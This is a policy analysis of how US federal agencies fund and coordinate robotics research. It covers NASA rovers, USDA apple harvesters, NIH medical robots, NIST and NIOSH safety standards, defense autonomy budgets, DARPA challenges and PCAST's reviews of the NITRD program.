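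In December 2025, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's Mars rovers, used Anthropic's Claude models to plan a route for the Perseverance rover. The models examined orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters two days later, the first drives on another world that an AI had planned. NASA's announcement doesn't give the time saved, which would be the most useful measure of success, since human planners could already do the job.

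This AI did its planning on Earth. JPL is also developing rovers that can make more decisions themselves, with a four-wheeled prototype, ERNEST. NASA reported that ERNEST covered 26 kilometers in 37 hours of driving, with little human help, in a 2026 desert test. It reached 1 kilometer an hour, about ten times the top speed of the current Mars rovers. Faster rovers need better onboard decision-making because, at that speed, a rover on Mars could travel about 400 meters before a command from Earth stopped it.

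ERNEST can lift its wheels over obstacles, but at first an engineer had to direct it with a joystick. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error. The team ran most of the trials in a simulation based on measurements of the real rover, sometimes completing thousands of hours in a weekend. ERNEST has since crossed rubble, steps and steep slopes on its own. The team is now working to combine this skill with long-range navigation, so the rover can decide whether to climb over an obstacle or go around it.

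JPL started the project in 2022 with internal research funds, and two programs in NASA's Science Mission Directorate now pay for it. JPL is only partly an in-house laboratory, because the California Institute of Technology manages it under contract. NASA plans to open that contract to competition when it expires in 2028, according to *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026).

Signal delay is a much smaller problem on the Moon, because signals get there in little more than a second. Autonomy is still useful there because it saves operators' time, especially when several robots work together. *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) describes a planned NASA mission with three small rovers, which will get a single instruction to work out among themselves how to explore a patch of ground.

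Robots in orbit could repair satellites that people can't easily reach. NASA's Fly Foundational Robots mission, due for launch in late 2027, will test a commercial robot arm in low Earth orbit. The arm will first pick up and move a replaceable module, as a repair would require. NASA says the arm can also use tools and walk across a spacecraft's structure.

This mission requires coordination even within NASA. A headquarters portfolio for in-space servicing and assembly funds it, and the Goddard Space Flight Center manages it. Motiv Space Systems (now Rocket Lab Robotics) is supplying the arm under a small-business award, and another company will fly it through a flight-test program run by a second NASA center. In May 2026, NASA merged its space technology and aeronautics directorates into the Research and Technology Mission Directorate. The orbital arm presumably belongs there now, but the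 rovers remain with the science directorate, so NASA's robotics work is still split between directorates.

After NASA engineers have tried out their own software on the arm, "guest roboticists" from companies, universities and other government agencies can run theirs. NASA has also invited U.S. researchers, including highly qualified graduate students, to compete for time on the arm. NASA in turn benefits from technology that others have paid for, such as Anthropic's AI models and the cave-exploring robots that JPL developed with DARPA money.

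### USDA: robots that have to pay for themselves

Labor accounts for 56 to 65 percent of the cost of producing apples, according to the Agricultural Research Service's *Dual-Arm Robot Can Save Time and Labor Costs*, and picking is the largest single cost. A harvesting robot has to find fruit behind leaves and branches, pick it without bruising it, and do so cheaply enough to compete with human pickers.

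USDA funds robotics research in two main ways. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards grants, mostly to universities, and the Agricultural Research Service (ARS), which calls itself the department's "chief scientific in-house research agency", does its own research. University and ARS researchers often work together. For example, Michigan State University and the ARS sugar beet and bean unit in Michigan developed a robotic apple harvester. Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues (2026), a team that includes one ARS scientist and five people from the university, published a paper on robotic apple harvesting in June. USDA has put $3.5 million into a four-year project on the harvester, according to the MSU Innovation Center's *Apple of my AI*.

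The idea for the harvester came partly from growers. ARS researcher Renfu Lu and his team had built a machine that sorted apples in the orchard as people fed them in. Milkovich reports in the magazine *Good Fruit Grower* that during trials, some growers asked why a robot couldn't pick the apples too. The team later returned to a Michigan farm with a prototype that picked apples with suction cups and dropped them onto a padded ramp.

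The latest version has two arms. The Agricultural Research Service's *Harvesting Apples In 2025* reports that it harvests up to 34 percent more efficiently than the one-armed version, and calls the design "commercially viable". That claim seems premature, because a second arm adds cost and a 34 percent gain is far from double the output. The announcement doesn't give the machine's price or a cost per apple.

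The share of apples the robot can pick is just as important. An economic analysis from Washington State University assumes that current prototypes harvest 60 percent of the fruit and that people pick the rest. Lu's team is aiming for 80 percent, according to *USDA's next-gen apple robot targets 80 percent picking rate*, a 2026 interview with him. That would halve the number of apples left for people, from 400 to 200 in every 1,000. Labor costs would probably fall by less than half, because pickers would still have to walk to most of the trees, and the apples a robot misses are likely to be harder to pick.

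The harvester also inspects apples for quality. It sorts them in the orchard, separating those good enough for fresh sale from those for juice or sauce, so growers don't have to pay to store and pack fruit that will sell cheaply. Another USDA agency, the Food Safety and Inspection Service, is responsible for the safety of meat and poultry.

Robotics fits USDA's current priorities well, at least when it saves farmers money. USDA's *Directive on Departmental Research and Development Priorities* (2025), signed on December 30, requires new research to serve at least one item on a list of departmental priorities. The first is to make farmers and ranchers more profitable, and the examples include more mechanization and automation, the trade magazine Quality Assurance reported. A robotic harvester clearly qualifies, but a project to improve the sense of touch in all kinds of robots would be harder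 to justify, even if harvesters eventually benefited.

USDA contributes to coordination mainly through its connection with farming and its grant money. By funding robotics jointly with NSF, NIFA can get basic research that it would struggle to fund alone. But official lists can exaggerate how much robotics USDA supports. In its November 2024 report, the National Science and Technology Council included USDA programs on soil carbon and regional climate partnerships among its robotics examples, although neither program's description mentions robots.

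### NIH: robots as a form of treatment

NIH's institutes and centers fund robots that might help with a health problem. The National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering supports medical technology in general, while others specialize in a disease or a part of the body. NIH has its own laboratories, but most of its money goes to outside researchers as grants. The most recent government list of individual NIH robotics projects is in the November 2024 report, which covers plans for fiscal 2025.

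One of the projects develops robotic tools for surgery inside the eye, particularly on the retina. The retina is about a quarter of a millimeter thick, and even a skilled surgeon's hand trembles by about a tenth of a millimeter. In one common design, the surgeon and the robot hold the same instrument. Sensors measure how hard the surgeon is pushing, and the robot moves the instrument slowly in the direction of the push. This smooths out the tremor and can limit the force on the tissue.

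The other project, PostureCheck, is an addition to BURT, a robotic device people use to practice arm movements after a stroke. Patients who can't straighten their elbow often lean forward instead. This gets the hand to the target but trains the wrong movement, so a therapist has to keep watching. PostureCheck is meant to encourage correct exercise without constant supervision. If it works, one therapist could probably treat several patients at once.

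Assistive devices, such as powered exoskeletons and robot arms for wheelchairs, help people live with a disability that may not improve. NSF also funds technology for people with disabilities, so a team with a new device may be able to choose between NIH and NSF.

NSF and NIH reviewers use different criteria. NSF reviewers assess a project's intellectual merit, meaning its potential to advance knowledge, and its broader benefits to society. Since January 2025, NIH reviewers have given one score for a project's importance and another for its rigor and feasibility, and have checked whether the team has the expertise and resources to carry it out. They also give an overall score for the project's likely impact. An advisory council then considers the application, and the institute decides whether the project fits its own health priorities.

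Suppose one team has invented a motor that would halve the weight of a powered glove for stroke patients, but has tested it only on a workbench. NSF reviewers might like the motor because it could improve many kinds of robots. NIH reviewers would probably want to know what patients could do with a lighter glove that they can't do now. A second team wants to give an existing glove to 80 patients and compare them with 80 others who spend the same time in ordinary therapy. NSF would probably turn this down because it involves little new engineering and NSF doesn't normally fund clinical trials. NIH might well support it, since the result could change how hospitals treat stroke.

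The NIH and NSF review systems overlap. NIH reviewers count innovation as part of a project's importance, and NSF reviewers can count better health as a benefit to society. But a joint program has to compare projects like these two directly. This may help explain why NIH had stopped considering surgical robots under the joint robotics calls by 2015.

NIH seems to coordinate its robotics research less than NASA or USDA does. It took part in only one of the eight coordination activities listed for the robotics working group, the one on exoskeleton standards, and the November 2024 report names no other agency as a partner in the eye surgery project or PostureCheck. NIH could offer other agencies its experience with clinical trials and its links to doctors and patients. It benefits from sensors, motors and software that other agencies have funded, but its grant holders can often buy these or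 read about them without any agreement between agencies.

### Standards at NIST and worker safety at NIOSH

NIST develops ways to measure how well robots work, mostly in its own laboratories. For example, it has designed standard ramps, stairs and other obstacles for testing search robots, so that a fire department or an army can compare machines from different makers on the same course. NIST staff also help write voluntary standards with companies and other agencies, but NIST doesn't regulate robots.

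Two of these standards are particularly important for workplaces. R15.06, which came out in a new edition in 2025, covers industrial robots, including those that work beside people. R15.08 covers mobile robots, such as those that carry goods around a warehouse. Mobile robots need their own standard because they travel through the building, so a factory can't fence them off as it can a fixed arm.

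NIOSH, the workplace safety institute, studies how robots injure people and how employers can prevent it. It works with NIST on both standards. NIST can measure how hard a robot arm hits something, and NIOSH can investigate why a worker was in the arm's path.

The President's 2026 request would have cut NIST's robotics research by 14 percent from the 2025 estimate. The National Science and Technology Council lists no robotics money for NIOSH under that request. In April 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services had sent layoff notices to most of NIOSH's staff, though it later withdrew many of them.

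The robotics funding at risk was only 1.3 percent of the category's total in 2025. But NIOSH took part in six of the robotics group's eight coordination activities, so losing the institute would have damaged coordination far out of proportion to the funding.

### From planetary caves to coal mines

NASA scientists want to explore caves on Mars and the Moon, where a robot would have no satellite navigation or daylight and rock would block its radio signals. Rescuers face similar conditions in a coal mine after an explosion, along with poisonous gas and falling rock. JPL and NIOSH have worked together on robots for underground rescue, building on JPL's part in the Subterranean Challenge, a DARPA competition.

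| Date | Event | Who paid or provided the site |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Teams begin work for the competition, including one led by JPL | DARPA funds JPL's team |
| August 2019 | First round, in research mines near Pittsburgh; JPL's team comes second | DARPA runs the event, and NIOSH provides the mines |
| February 2020 | Second round, in an unfinished nuclear power plant; JPL's team wins | DARPA |
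| September 2021 | Final, in a cavern in Kentucky | DARPA |
| November 2024 | The National Science and Technology Council lists a JPL and NIOSH project on underground search and rescue | No amount published |

The teams in the competition had to solve problems common to space missions and mine rescues. Their robots had to map unknown tunnels, find objects such as backpacks and dummies that stood in for survivors, and report the objects' locations. Radio contact often failed, so a robot had to decide whether to keep exploring or go back to where it could send a message. Some teams had their robots drop small radio relays along the way.

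JPL and NIOSH both belonged to NITRD's robotics working group, so their staff could have planned the later project there. But the project more likely came from the competition, since JPL's engineers had already taken their robots into NIOSH's mines in 2019. DARPA, which had paid for most of the earlier work, was not on the group's 2024 list of participating agencies.

Researchers probably carried the technology from one agency to the other, but DARPA helped by supplying money and a deadline, and NIOSH by supplying a realistic place to test the robots. This gave the engineers a practical reason to work with NIOSH, which a monthly meeting would not have done. The working group may have helped maintain contact afterwards.

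The transfer also seems incomplete, since there is no clear public evidence that mine rescue teams were using robots from the JPL and NIOSH project by late 2026. A rescue robot has to work after months in storage, and its electronics must not ignite methane, while a competition robot has a team of engineers beside it and needs to last only a few days.

### Why mission agencies may coordinate weakly

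Agency managers answer to the congressional committees that fund them, and the committees that fund NASA, USDA and NIH mostly want to hear about space missions, farms and health. A NASA manager with $2 million could improve a robot joint for a planned Moon rover or help build a shared library of touch recordings. Congress may ask why if the joint fails, but it probably won't notice if nobody builds the library.

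Recent policy has strengthened this incentive. USDA's directive ties new research to departmental goals, and NASA (2026) listed "increase mission focus" as an aim of its reorganization. These aims are reasonable, and neither agency has forbidden work with others, but a robotics manager at either one now has to justify more carefully any spending on research that mainly helps others.

The agencies also work on different schedules, so a joint call for proposals with a single deadline will inconvenience at least one of them. Michigan's apple harvest lasts from about August to October, so an ARS team that misses it may wait almost a year to test its robot again. NASA must have its orbital arm ready for a launch in late 2027, and good opportunities to launch to Mars come only about every 26 months. NIH usually accepts new applications three times a year and then takes several months to review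 them.

How an agency spends its money also affects how easily it can join a shared program. NIFA, NIH and NSF all award grants to universities, so they can share an application form and a panel of reviewers, even if they disagree about what makes a good project. Much of NASA's robotics money goes to JPL and to companies under contract, so it would be harder to include in a common call, though NASA was part of the National Robotics Initiative from the start.

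Robotics is also a tiny part of these agencies' work. Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, reported the Senate subcommittee's proposal in November. NASA's reported robotics research in fiscal 2024 equals about 0.1 percent of the proposed $24.9 billion. At NIH, robotics was about 0.05 percent of research spending in 2024. NASA's figure leaves out most of the cost of its robots. Perseverance alone cost more than $2 billion, but that money belongs to particular missions and isn't available for a joint program.

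A small budget could also be a reason to cooperate, because an agency that can't afford much research has more to gain from research done by others. USDA fits this argument fairly well, since it reports the least robotics spending of the three agencies and yet is the only one that clearly kept up joint funding with NSF. But someone still has to negotiate joint funding, and a senior official is unlikely to spend much time on such a small part of the budget.

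### What mission agencies can offer

Mission agencies also have contact with the people who will use the robots, which NSF mostly lacks. Growers advised Lu's team, for example, and clinicians who work with NIH can tell an engineer early in a project that a device takes too long to sterilize.

The agencies can also provide test sites that a university could hardly build itself. NASA will have an arm in orbit, NIOSH has research mines, and ARS works with commercial orchards. Testing there is valuable because robots often fail in ways nobody planned for. A robot that works in a laboratory, where researchers choose where to put the apples, may fail in an orchard when wind moves the branches or the afternoon sun shines into the camera.

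NASA is better placed than USDA or NIH to help robotics companies by buying their products. It is buying Motiv's arm and will fly it, which gives a small company a paying customer and a chance to show other buyers that its product works in space. USDA doesn't buy harvesters for growers, and NIH doesn't equip the country's hospitals with surgical robots. They can fund trials that make a product more convincing, but farmers and hospitals decide whether it is worth the price.

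Mission agencies may therefore contribute more to robotics than their research budgets suggest, because the budget categories count research spending but not the value of a grower's advice or of two weeks in a mine. An agency can let another agency's researchers use a site or talk to its users, which is much easier to arrange than a joint call for proposals because the agencies don't have to pool their money or agree on a common review.

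## Defense robotics research and its place in civilian coordination

The Department of Defense reported $287.2 million of robotics research to NITRD in the estimates for fiscal 2025, about two-thirds of the category's $427.9 million. NASA, USDA and NIH together reported $49.0 million. Coordinating federal robotics research therefore depends heavily on a department that has its own committees, keeps some of its work secret, and spends far more on robots than NITRD counts.

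### Who spends the money

The National Science and Technology Council publishes a single robotics figure for the whole Defense Department except DARPA, so outsiders can't tell how much comes from the Army or the Navy. It does list the bodies whose computing research it counts, which include the Army and Air Force research laboratories, the Office of Naval Research, the Space Force, the Missile Defense Agency, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

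The table below gives an example of each main body's work. The first four examples come from Bornstein's conference presentation *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) and an outside review, the National Research Council's *2013-2014 Assessment of the Army Research Laboratory* (2014). These examples are about a decade old, so the projects have probably ended, but they show the kind of work each body does.

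| Body | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Army Research Laboratory | The Army's own research laboratory, which also works with universities and companies | Robots that can get back upright after tipping over |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | The Air Force's own research laboratory | Three small drones that search for a target and track it together |
| Office of Naval Research | Funds research for the Navy and Marine Corps | Underwater vehicles that cooperate, with ideas borrowed from schools of fish |
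| Office of the Secretary | Oversees research across the department and funds some itself | A study of whether to license autonomous machines much as the services qualify human operators |
| DARPA | Funds high-risk projects, mostly at companies and universities | Ways to show that machines that learn will still behave safely |

The Defense Department requested $29.0 million less for robotics in 2025 than the 2024 level, partly because the Office of the Secretary was ending some funding for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions, according to the National Science and Technology Council.

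### DARPA's blank entry

DARPA has no robotics figure for 2024, 2025 or 2026, although it is one of the world's best-known funders of robots. The National Science and Technology Council doesn't explain why the figure is missing.

The most likely reason is that DARPA reports its autonomy research under AI, where NITRD's guidance puts general methods and software-only systems. The best evidence is Assured Autonomy, the program in the table on safe learning machines. DARPA had evidently been reporting it as AI, because in November 2024 the National Science and Technology Council named the end of the program as one reason DARPA's AI request had fallen by $32.8 million.

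Spending on some DARPA robots may not appear in NITRD's figures at all. DARPA's budget is about $4 billion a year, and it reported about a third of that to NITRD for 2025. More than half of the reported amount was for electronics. An experimental uncrewed ship, for example, needs clever software, but most of the money may go toward building the ship.

The blank doesn't change NITRD's overall total if DARPA reports the work under AI. It does make the robotics category too small and understates how much of it is military. DARPA reported $323.9 million under AI for 2025. Nobody outside the agency can say how much of this was for robots, but a simple calculation gives the range:

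| Share of DARPA's AI research that is really robotics | Robotics category, 2025 | Defense share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $427.9 million | 67% |
| A quarter | $508.9 million | 72% |
| All of it | $751.8 million | 81% |

The last row is certainly too high, since DARPA also funds AI unrelated to robots. But even a modest share of that amount would add more to the robotics category than NASA, USDA and NIH do together.

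### What NITRD leaves out

NITRD's spending totals cover computing research but not the cost of turning a prototype into a weapon or buying it in quantity. They probably also exclude most classified research, given the 1991 act's exemption for classified systems. The annual report doesn't address this, but the National Security Agency takes part in NITRD and is not on the report's list of defense bodies whose spending is counted.

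The department itself publishes a much larger figure. Its fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and was the first to give it a separate section, according to the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*. The 2027 request is larger, with $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems in the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026).

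| Figure | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Defense robotics research in NITRD, 2026 request | $197.0 million | The robotics category only |
| Defense and DARPA robotics and AI research in NITRD, 2026 request | $779.1 million | The robotics and AI categories together |
| The department's autonomy section, 2026 request | $13.4 billion | Aircraft, vehicles, vessels and software, including purchases |
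| The department's drone and autonomy plans, 2027 request | $74.2 billion | Similar items, plus defenses against enemy drones |

The robotics research that Defense reports to NITRD equals about 1.5 percent of the department's figure for autonomy in the same year. Adding all of the department's AI research, and DARPA's, raises the share to just under 6 percent.

Of the $13.4 billion, $9.4 billion was for aircraft. Surface vessels would get $1.7 billion, shared software and similar technology $1.2 billion, and ground vehicles $210 million. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* gives $734 million for underwater systems. The official transcript gives $7.34 million, but that must be an error, because the parts would then fall almost $900 million short of the total.

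The two counts also moved in opposite directions in the 2026 request. The department's robotics research in NITRD fell 31 percent from the 2025 estimate, while the Navy alone asked for $5.3 billion for autonomy, $2.2 billion more than the year before. A civilian official who relied on NITRD's tables would have thought Defense was retreating from robotics, when it was seeking money to buy much more. This matters to civilian agencies because purchases on that scale can draw companies and engineers away from farm or hospital robots.

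### The Autonomy Community of Interest

The Defense Department also has to coordinate its own research, because its laboratories belong to separate services with separate budgets. In 2015, it did this partly through the Autonomy Community of Interest, a network of defense scientists, engineers and purchasing staff. Bornstein, who led the network, said its purpose was to examine the department's research on autonomy, find gaps and suggest where to invest.

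The community divided the research into four themes:

1. how machines perceive, reason and learn
2. how people and autonomous systems work together
3. how large teams of machines organize themselves
4. how to test systems whose behavior nobody can fully predict.

Each theme had two leaders from different organizations. For instance, an Army laboratory and a Navy laboratory led the work on teams of machines. The department's count of autonomy research came to $149 million in the President's budget for fiscal 2015, and no service or agency accounted for more than 29 percent. That total included DARPA's money, so it was more complete in this respect than NITRD's robotics category is now.

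The community's listed tasks were to help agencies work together, report on the health of the field, spot research opportunities and measure progress. Bornstein doesn't mention any power to move money. The community resembled a NITRD working group in this respect, although its members all worked for the same secretary.

A related program, the Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative, had seven projects, one of which linked Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories through a common virtual test setup. The project aimed to let one person direct several drones by "calling a play", as a football coach does, or take over the details by hand. Because the laboratories shared the setup, they could try out each other's ideas without rebuilding them.

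It is unclear whether the community still meets or what took over its work on research. The department's recent efforts to coordinate its autonomy work are mostly about buying and using drones.

### The move toward central control in 2025 and 2026

When the Defense Department first published a total for its autonomy funding, the $13.4 billion was spread across 348 budget lines, only 62 of them for procurement (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*). The department has since tried several ways of putting somebody in charge of it.

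The first was the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). It took over from Replicator, a 2023 plan to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. According to an opinion article in Defense One (2026), Replicator ended in late 2025 because of stalled progress, unsteady funding and the lack of a permanent home. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the department's acting budget chief called the new group a "pathfinder" that tests companies' systems and gives the companies live feedback.

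The group had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the President requested nearly $54 billion, more than 200 times as much, according to Task & Purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the request at $54.6 billion, $1 billion more than the department's own overview. Either amount is several times what all federal agencies report to NITRD for computing research. But a department official told Task & Purpose that the request also covers training, maintenance and purchases, so the increase does not make the group a research funder of that size.

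Williams (2026) reported in July, in *Under new management*, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had created the position of portfolio manager for unmanned systems, which reports directly to the department's top leadership. The department had already placed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office under the authority of the under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025.

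The most ambitious plan is for a new military command for robot warfare. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed one in June 2026, to be led by a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Hegseth announced his own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, in a speech on September 30 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants it to have some of the powers of a military service.

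*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that set out the next steps. The department will discuss the command's purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December, send the President its choice of commander by January 7, and have a first version of the command working by October 1, 2027. A new command of this kind needs a law, but if Congress doesn't pass one, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money is also uncertain because it depends on a separate budget bill that may not pass.

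This is a much stronger form of coordination than anything in NITRD. The department is trying to coordinate scattered programs by giving one commander authority and money, while the civilian agencies have relied on meetings and shared reports. It may not work smoothly, because in about a year the department has set up a group and a portfolio manager and announced a command, without making public a clear division of work between them.

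Civilian agencies could benefit from having a single office to contact about defense robotics. But the command's approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". With that mission and an October deadline, it will probably spend little time on shared standards or university research.

### Links with civilian agencies

Defense organizations held most of the seats on NITRD's robotics working group but took part in only three of its eight listed coordination activities, while NIOSH, with one seat, took part in six. DARPA was not a member, so the group lacked the defense agency most likely to know what robots might do in ten years.

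The Defense Department funds some research jointly with civilian agencies, but the amounts are small. The Air Force's basic research office has worked with NASA and NSF on computer circuits modeled on the brain, one of the examples the National Science and Technology Council gave for robotics in 2024. The department also contributed $7.2 million to the National AI Research Institutes for fiscal 2023, about 6 percent of the total, and $3 million the next year. It requested $2 million for 2025, less than 1 percent of what it reports under either robotics or AI. DARPA took part in the National Robotics Initiative only briefly.

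Defense and civilian agencies also work together on problems they share. Bornstein listed experiments with NASA in an Air Force program on trust, which studied how a machine can show people what it is doing and why. The program also examined how the Air Force's automatic system for keeping aircraft from hitting the ground performed in service. Trust matters to NASA too, because an astronaut who doesn't trust a robot won't use it. DARPA's competitions have involved civilian agencies more directly. For example, NIOSH lent its research mines for the Subterranean Challenge.

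The record may be thin partly because defense laboratories have plenty of other defense laboratories to work with. The robotics project with the most defense participants in the November 2024 annual report was an effort with Australia and Britain on autonomous systems that can cope with complex settings. It involved five American defense bodies and no civilian agency.

### From a desert race to driverless taxis

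The best-known example of defense robotics research that later served civilians is DARPA's series of races for driverless cars. In 2000, Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles operate without crews by 2015. DARPA offered prizes to anyone who could help meet that goal, including university teams and hobbyists.

| Date | Event | Money |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | In the first race, across the Mojave Desert, no vehicle gets even 8 miles along a course of about 140 | $1 million prize, not awarded |
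| October 2005 | Five vehicles finish a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's wins | $2 million prize |
| November 2007 | Vehicles drive among other traffic on the streets of a former air base, and Carnegie Mellon's wins | $3.5 million for the top three |
| 2009 | Google starts a self-driving car project and hires leading members of both winning teams | Private money |
| October 2020 | The project, now a company called Waymo, opens its driverless taxi service in the Phoenix area to the public | Private money |

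DARPA paid $5.5 million in prizes. It also paid to run the races and helped some of the 2007 teams with their costs. Private investors then spent billions of dollars to turn the idea into a service.

The teams' experience seems to have mattered more than any single invention. The 2004 race had shown how hard the problem was, and by 2007 a group of engineers had built complete vehicles and watched them fail. Google could hire these engineers, and although it might have started a similar project without the races, it would have had far fewer people to choose from.

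The military result was much weaker. The services missed the 2015 goal by a wide margin, and the fiscal 2026 request confirmed that the Army had canceled its Robotic Combat Vehicle, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Driving on city streets is difficult, but military vehicles may also face enemy fire and have to operate without lane markings or good maps.

NITRD had no evident part in this. DARPA announced a hard public test and let anyone try. A civilian agency could do the same, and NSF or the Department of Transportation could have afforded the prizes.

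### Does defense money help or distort robotics?

Supporters of defense funding can point first to its size. NSF, the next largest funder in the robotics category, reported less than a fifth as much as Defense for 2025. If Defense withdrew, no civilian agency could replace that money from its present budget.

They also have users who know what they need. The Army's project on robots that right themselves began because soldiers were having to retrieve stuck robots during combat. The National Research Council rated this work very highly. It also thought the laboratory's research on tiny moving machines could have civilian uses in drug delivery and chemical analysis.

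The laboratory's research was also fairly open. Its scientists published on robot intelligence in leading journals and conferences, and it hired former students from its university partnerships. Since 1985, presidential policy has been to leave federally funded basic research unrestricted wherever possible, unless it is classified, though research tends to become less open as a project gets closer to a weapon.

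Critics worry mostly about who chooses the research problems. The National Research Council panel that praised the Army's science also wanted it to address the Army's needs more closely. It asked the laboratory to clarify which problems in robot intelligence were specific to the Army, and suggested using Army scenarios to set performance goals for small robots. This advice is sensible for an Army laboratory, but when two-thirds of a field's federal money comes from a department with such needs, it affects what many researchers work on.

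Bornstein's list of long-term gaps in autonomy gives some idea of the effect. Its seven items include planning in uncertain surroundings and checking the safety of machines that learn. None is about weapons, and a hospital or a farm could use progress on almost all of them. But none is about touch or grip, which peach-picking and surgical robots both need. This is only a hint of a bias, because the list covers the software side of autonomy and the Army laboratory did study how robots handle objects.

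Some researchers object to the purpose of military funding. Benjamin Kuipers, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, has long refused it and has publicly explained why. Researchers like him need enough civilian funding to have a choice, and it makes little difference to them that the results of military-funded research are open or useful to hospitals.

There is too little evidence to show how different robotics would look with other funders. For basic research, the benefits of defense funding seem to outweigh the distortion, because so many of the problems are common to soldiers, farmers and surgeons. The balance gets worse if civilian funding shrinks. The President's 2027 request would raise the defense budget by 42 percent while cutting NSF by 55 percent, NIST by $993 million and USDA's university grants by $510 million, according to Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed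 $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*. Congress rejected very similar civilian cuts the year before. Rejecting them again would do more to keep robotics research balanced than any limit on defense funding.

The Defense Department's plans can change quickly, which is a problem for researchers who depend on its money. Its 2026 request would have cut the robotics research it reports to NITRD by almost a third in a year when it wanted to spend billions on drones. A university group halfway through a five-year study of robot teams usually can't switch to production when the department does, as a company can.

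## The PCAST reviews and what came of them

The law that set up NITRD calls for an outside committee to judge whether the program works. PCAST has had this task since 2005. Its 2015 review led to a separate budget category for robotics, but PCAST has repeated some of its advice for 14 years with little result.

### How the reviews work

Congress asks the committee to report to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee on how well agencies have carried out the program, whether it needs revising, whether its spending is well balanced, and whether the research helps keep the United States ahead in computing. Usually a small working group interviews officials and experts and drafts the report, and the full council approves it, as PCAST did in 2024.

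PCAST is not fully independent of the program it reviews. The OSTP director chaired or co-chaired it during all five reviews from 2010 to 2024. The director also sets NITRD's goals and appoints the head of its coordination office, so a harsh review of NITRD would partly be a criticism of the director.

| Review | Time since the previous one | Legal limit at the time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | – | – |
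| December 2010 | 3 years 4 months | 2 years |
| January 2013 | 2 years 1 month | 2 years |
| August 2015 | 2 years 7 months | 2 years |
| January 2021 | 5 years 5 months | 3 years |
| December 2024 | 3 years 11 months | 3 years |

The present law sets the time between reviews in fiscal years. If the old law did too, the 2013 and 2015 reviews were on time and the other three were late. The longest gap is partly due to President Trump not setting up his own PCAST until 2019.

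### The first three reviews

The 2007 review's top research priority was computing systems that interact with the physical world, a category that includes robots.

A 14-member group consulted more than 50 people from government, industry and universities for PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010). The report judged NITRD well coordinated but found its spending figures misleading. Experts had examined the 100 largest awards that NIH counted toward NITRD, which were worth nearly $600 million, or about half of NIH's NITRD total. They concluded that 2 to 11 percent of this money, roughly $12 million to $66 million, paid for research on computing itself. The rest paid for computing that supported medical research.

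This is probably the best evidence in any of the reviews, because it rests on individual awards rather than on what officials said about them. But it can't be applied to all of NIH's spending, because the largest awards are the most likely to pay for databases and other shared facilities, and smaller grants may well include more computing research. PCAST suspected that other agencies had the same problem, but those agencies' records weren't detailed enough to check.

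The 2010 group also wanted NSF and DARPA to work with mission agencies on more research into sensors, computing built into physical systems, and "innovative robotics". The group discussed machine learning mainly as a way to analyze data. The National Robotics Initiative began six months later, although researchers had already been pressing for something similar in their 2009 roadmap.

PCAST's next review, *Designing a Digital Future* (2013), mainly checked progress since 2010. Its three reviewers consulted more than 38 people. They counted the robotics initiative as progress but noted that agencies still mostly kept robotics separate from other work on computing in the physical world. Agencies had done much less on educational technology, energy and transportation.

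PCAST also found that some agencies were reluctant to count spending toward NITRD because doing so would raise their payments to the coordination office. It is unclear how much spending they left out for this reason.

### The 2015 review

A group of seven consulted more than 60 people for PCAST's *Ensuring Leadership in Federally Funded Research and Development in Information Technology* (2015). They included academic roboticists, a DARPA office director and OMB budget examiners. The group studied eight research areas:

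1. cybersecurity
2. health
3. large-scale data
4. computing and the physical world
5. privacy
6. systems that combine people and computers
7. high-capability computing
8. foundational research.

#### What it said about robotics and AI

The reviewers discussed robotics under computing and the physical world. They thought that federal programs covered only part of the field. The National Robotics Initiative mainly funded robots that work with people, and research on cyber-physical systems concentrated on formal models and techniques. Work on machines that operate by themselves, such as autonomous underwater vehicles, had lagged. The reviewers had the impression that Defense and DARPA spending on such work was flat or shrinking, but they couldn't check this because NITRD had no robotics category.

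The resulting recommendation has two parts and does not use the word "robot". In the first, PCAST asked NSF and DARPA to lead programs on "new approaches to robust autonomy", and on security, reliability, sensing and interaction with people. PCAST also asked them to support basic science on "the cognitive and social aspects of interactive physical systems".

The second part asked NIST and the mission agencies, "particularly" Defense, Transportation and NIH, to promote "open platforms and sharable infrastructure for research on physical systems". It listed agriculture among five fields of use but did not name USDA or NASA, even though both had helped found the robotics initiative.

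This was good advice for research on robot hands. The reviewers called handling materials and living tissue an unsolved problem, and wrote that machines often have to combine vision, touch and force. A shared library of touch recordings would have fitted the second part well. But the recommendation gave no budget or deadline and put nobody in charge of the shared infrastructure.

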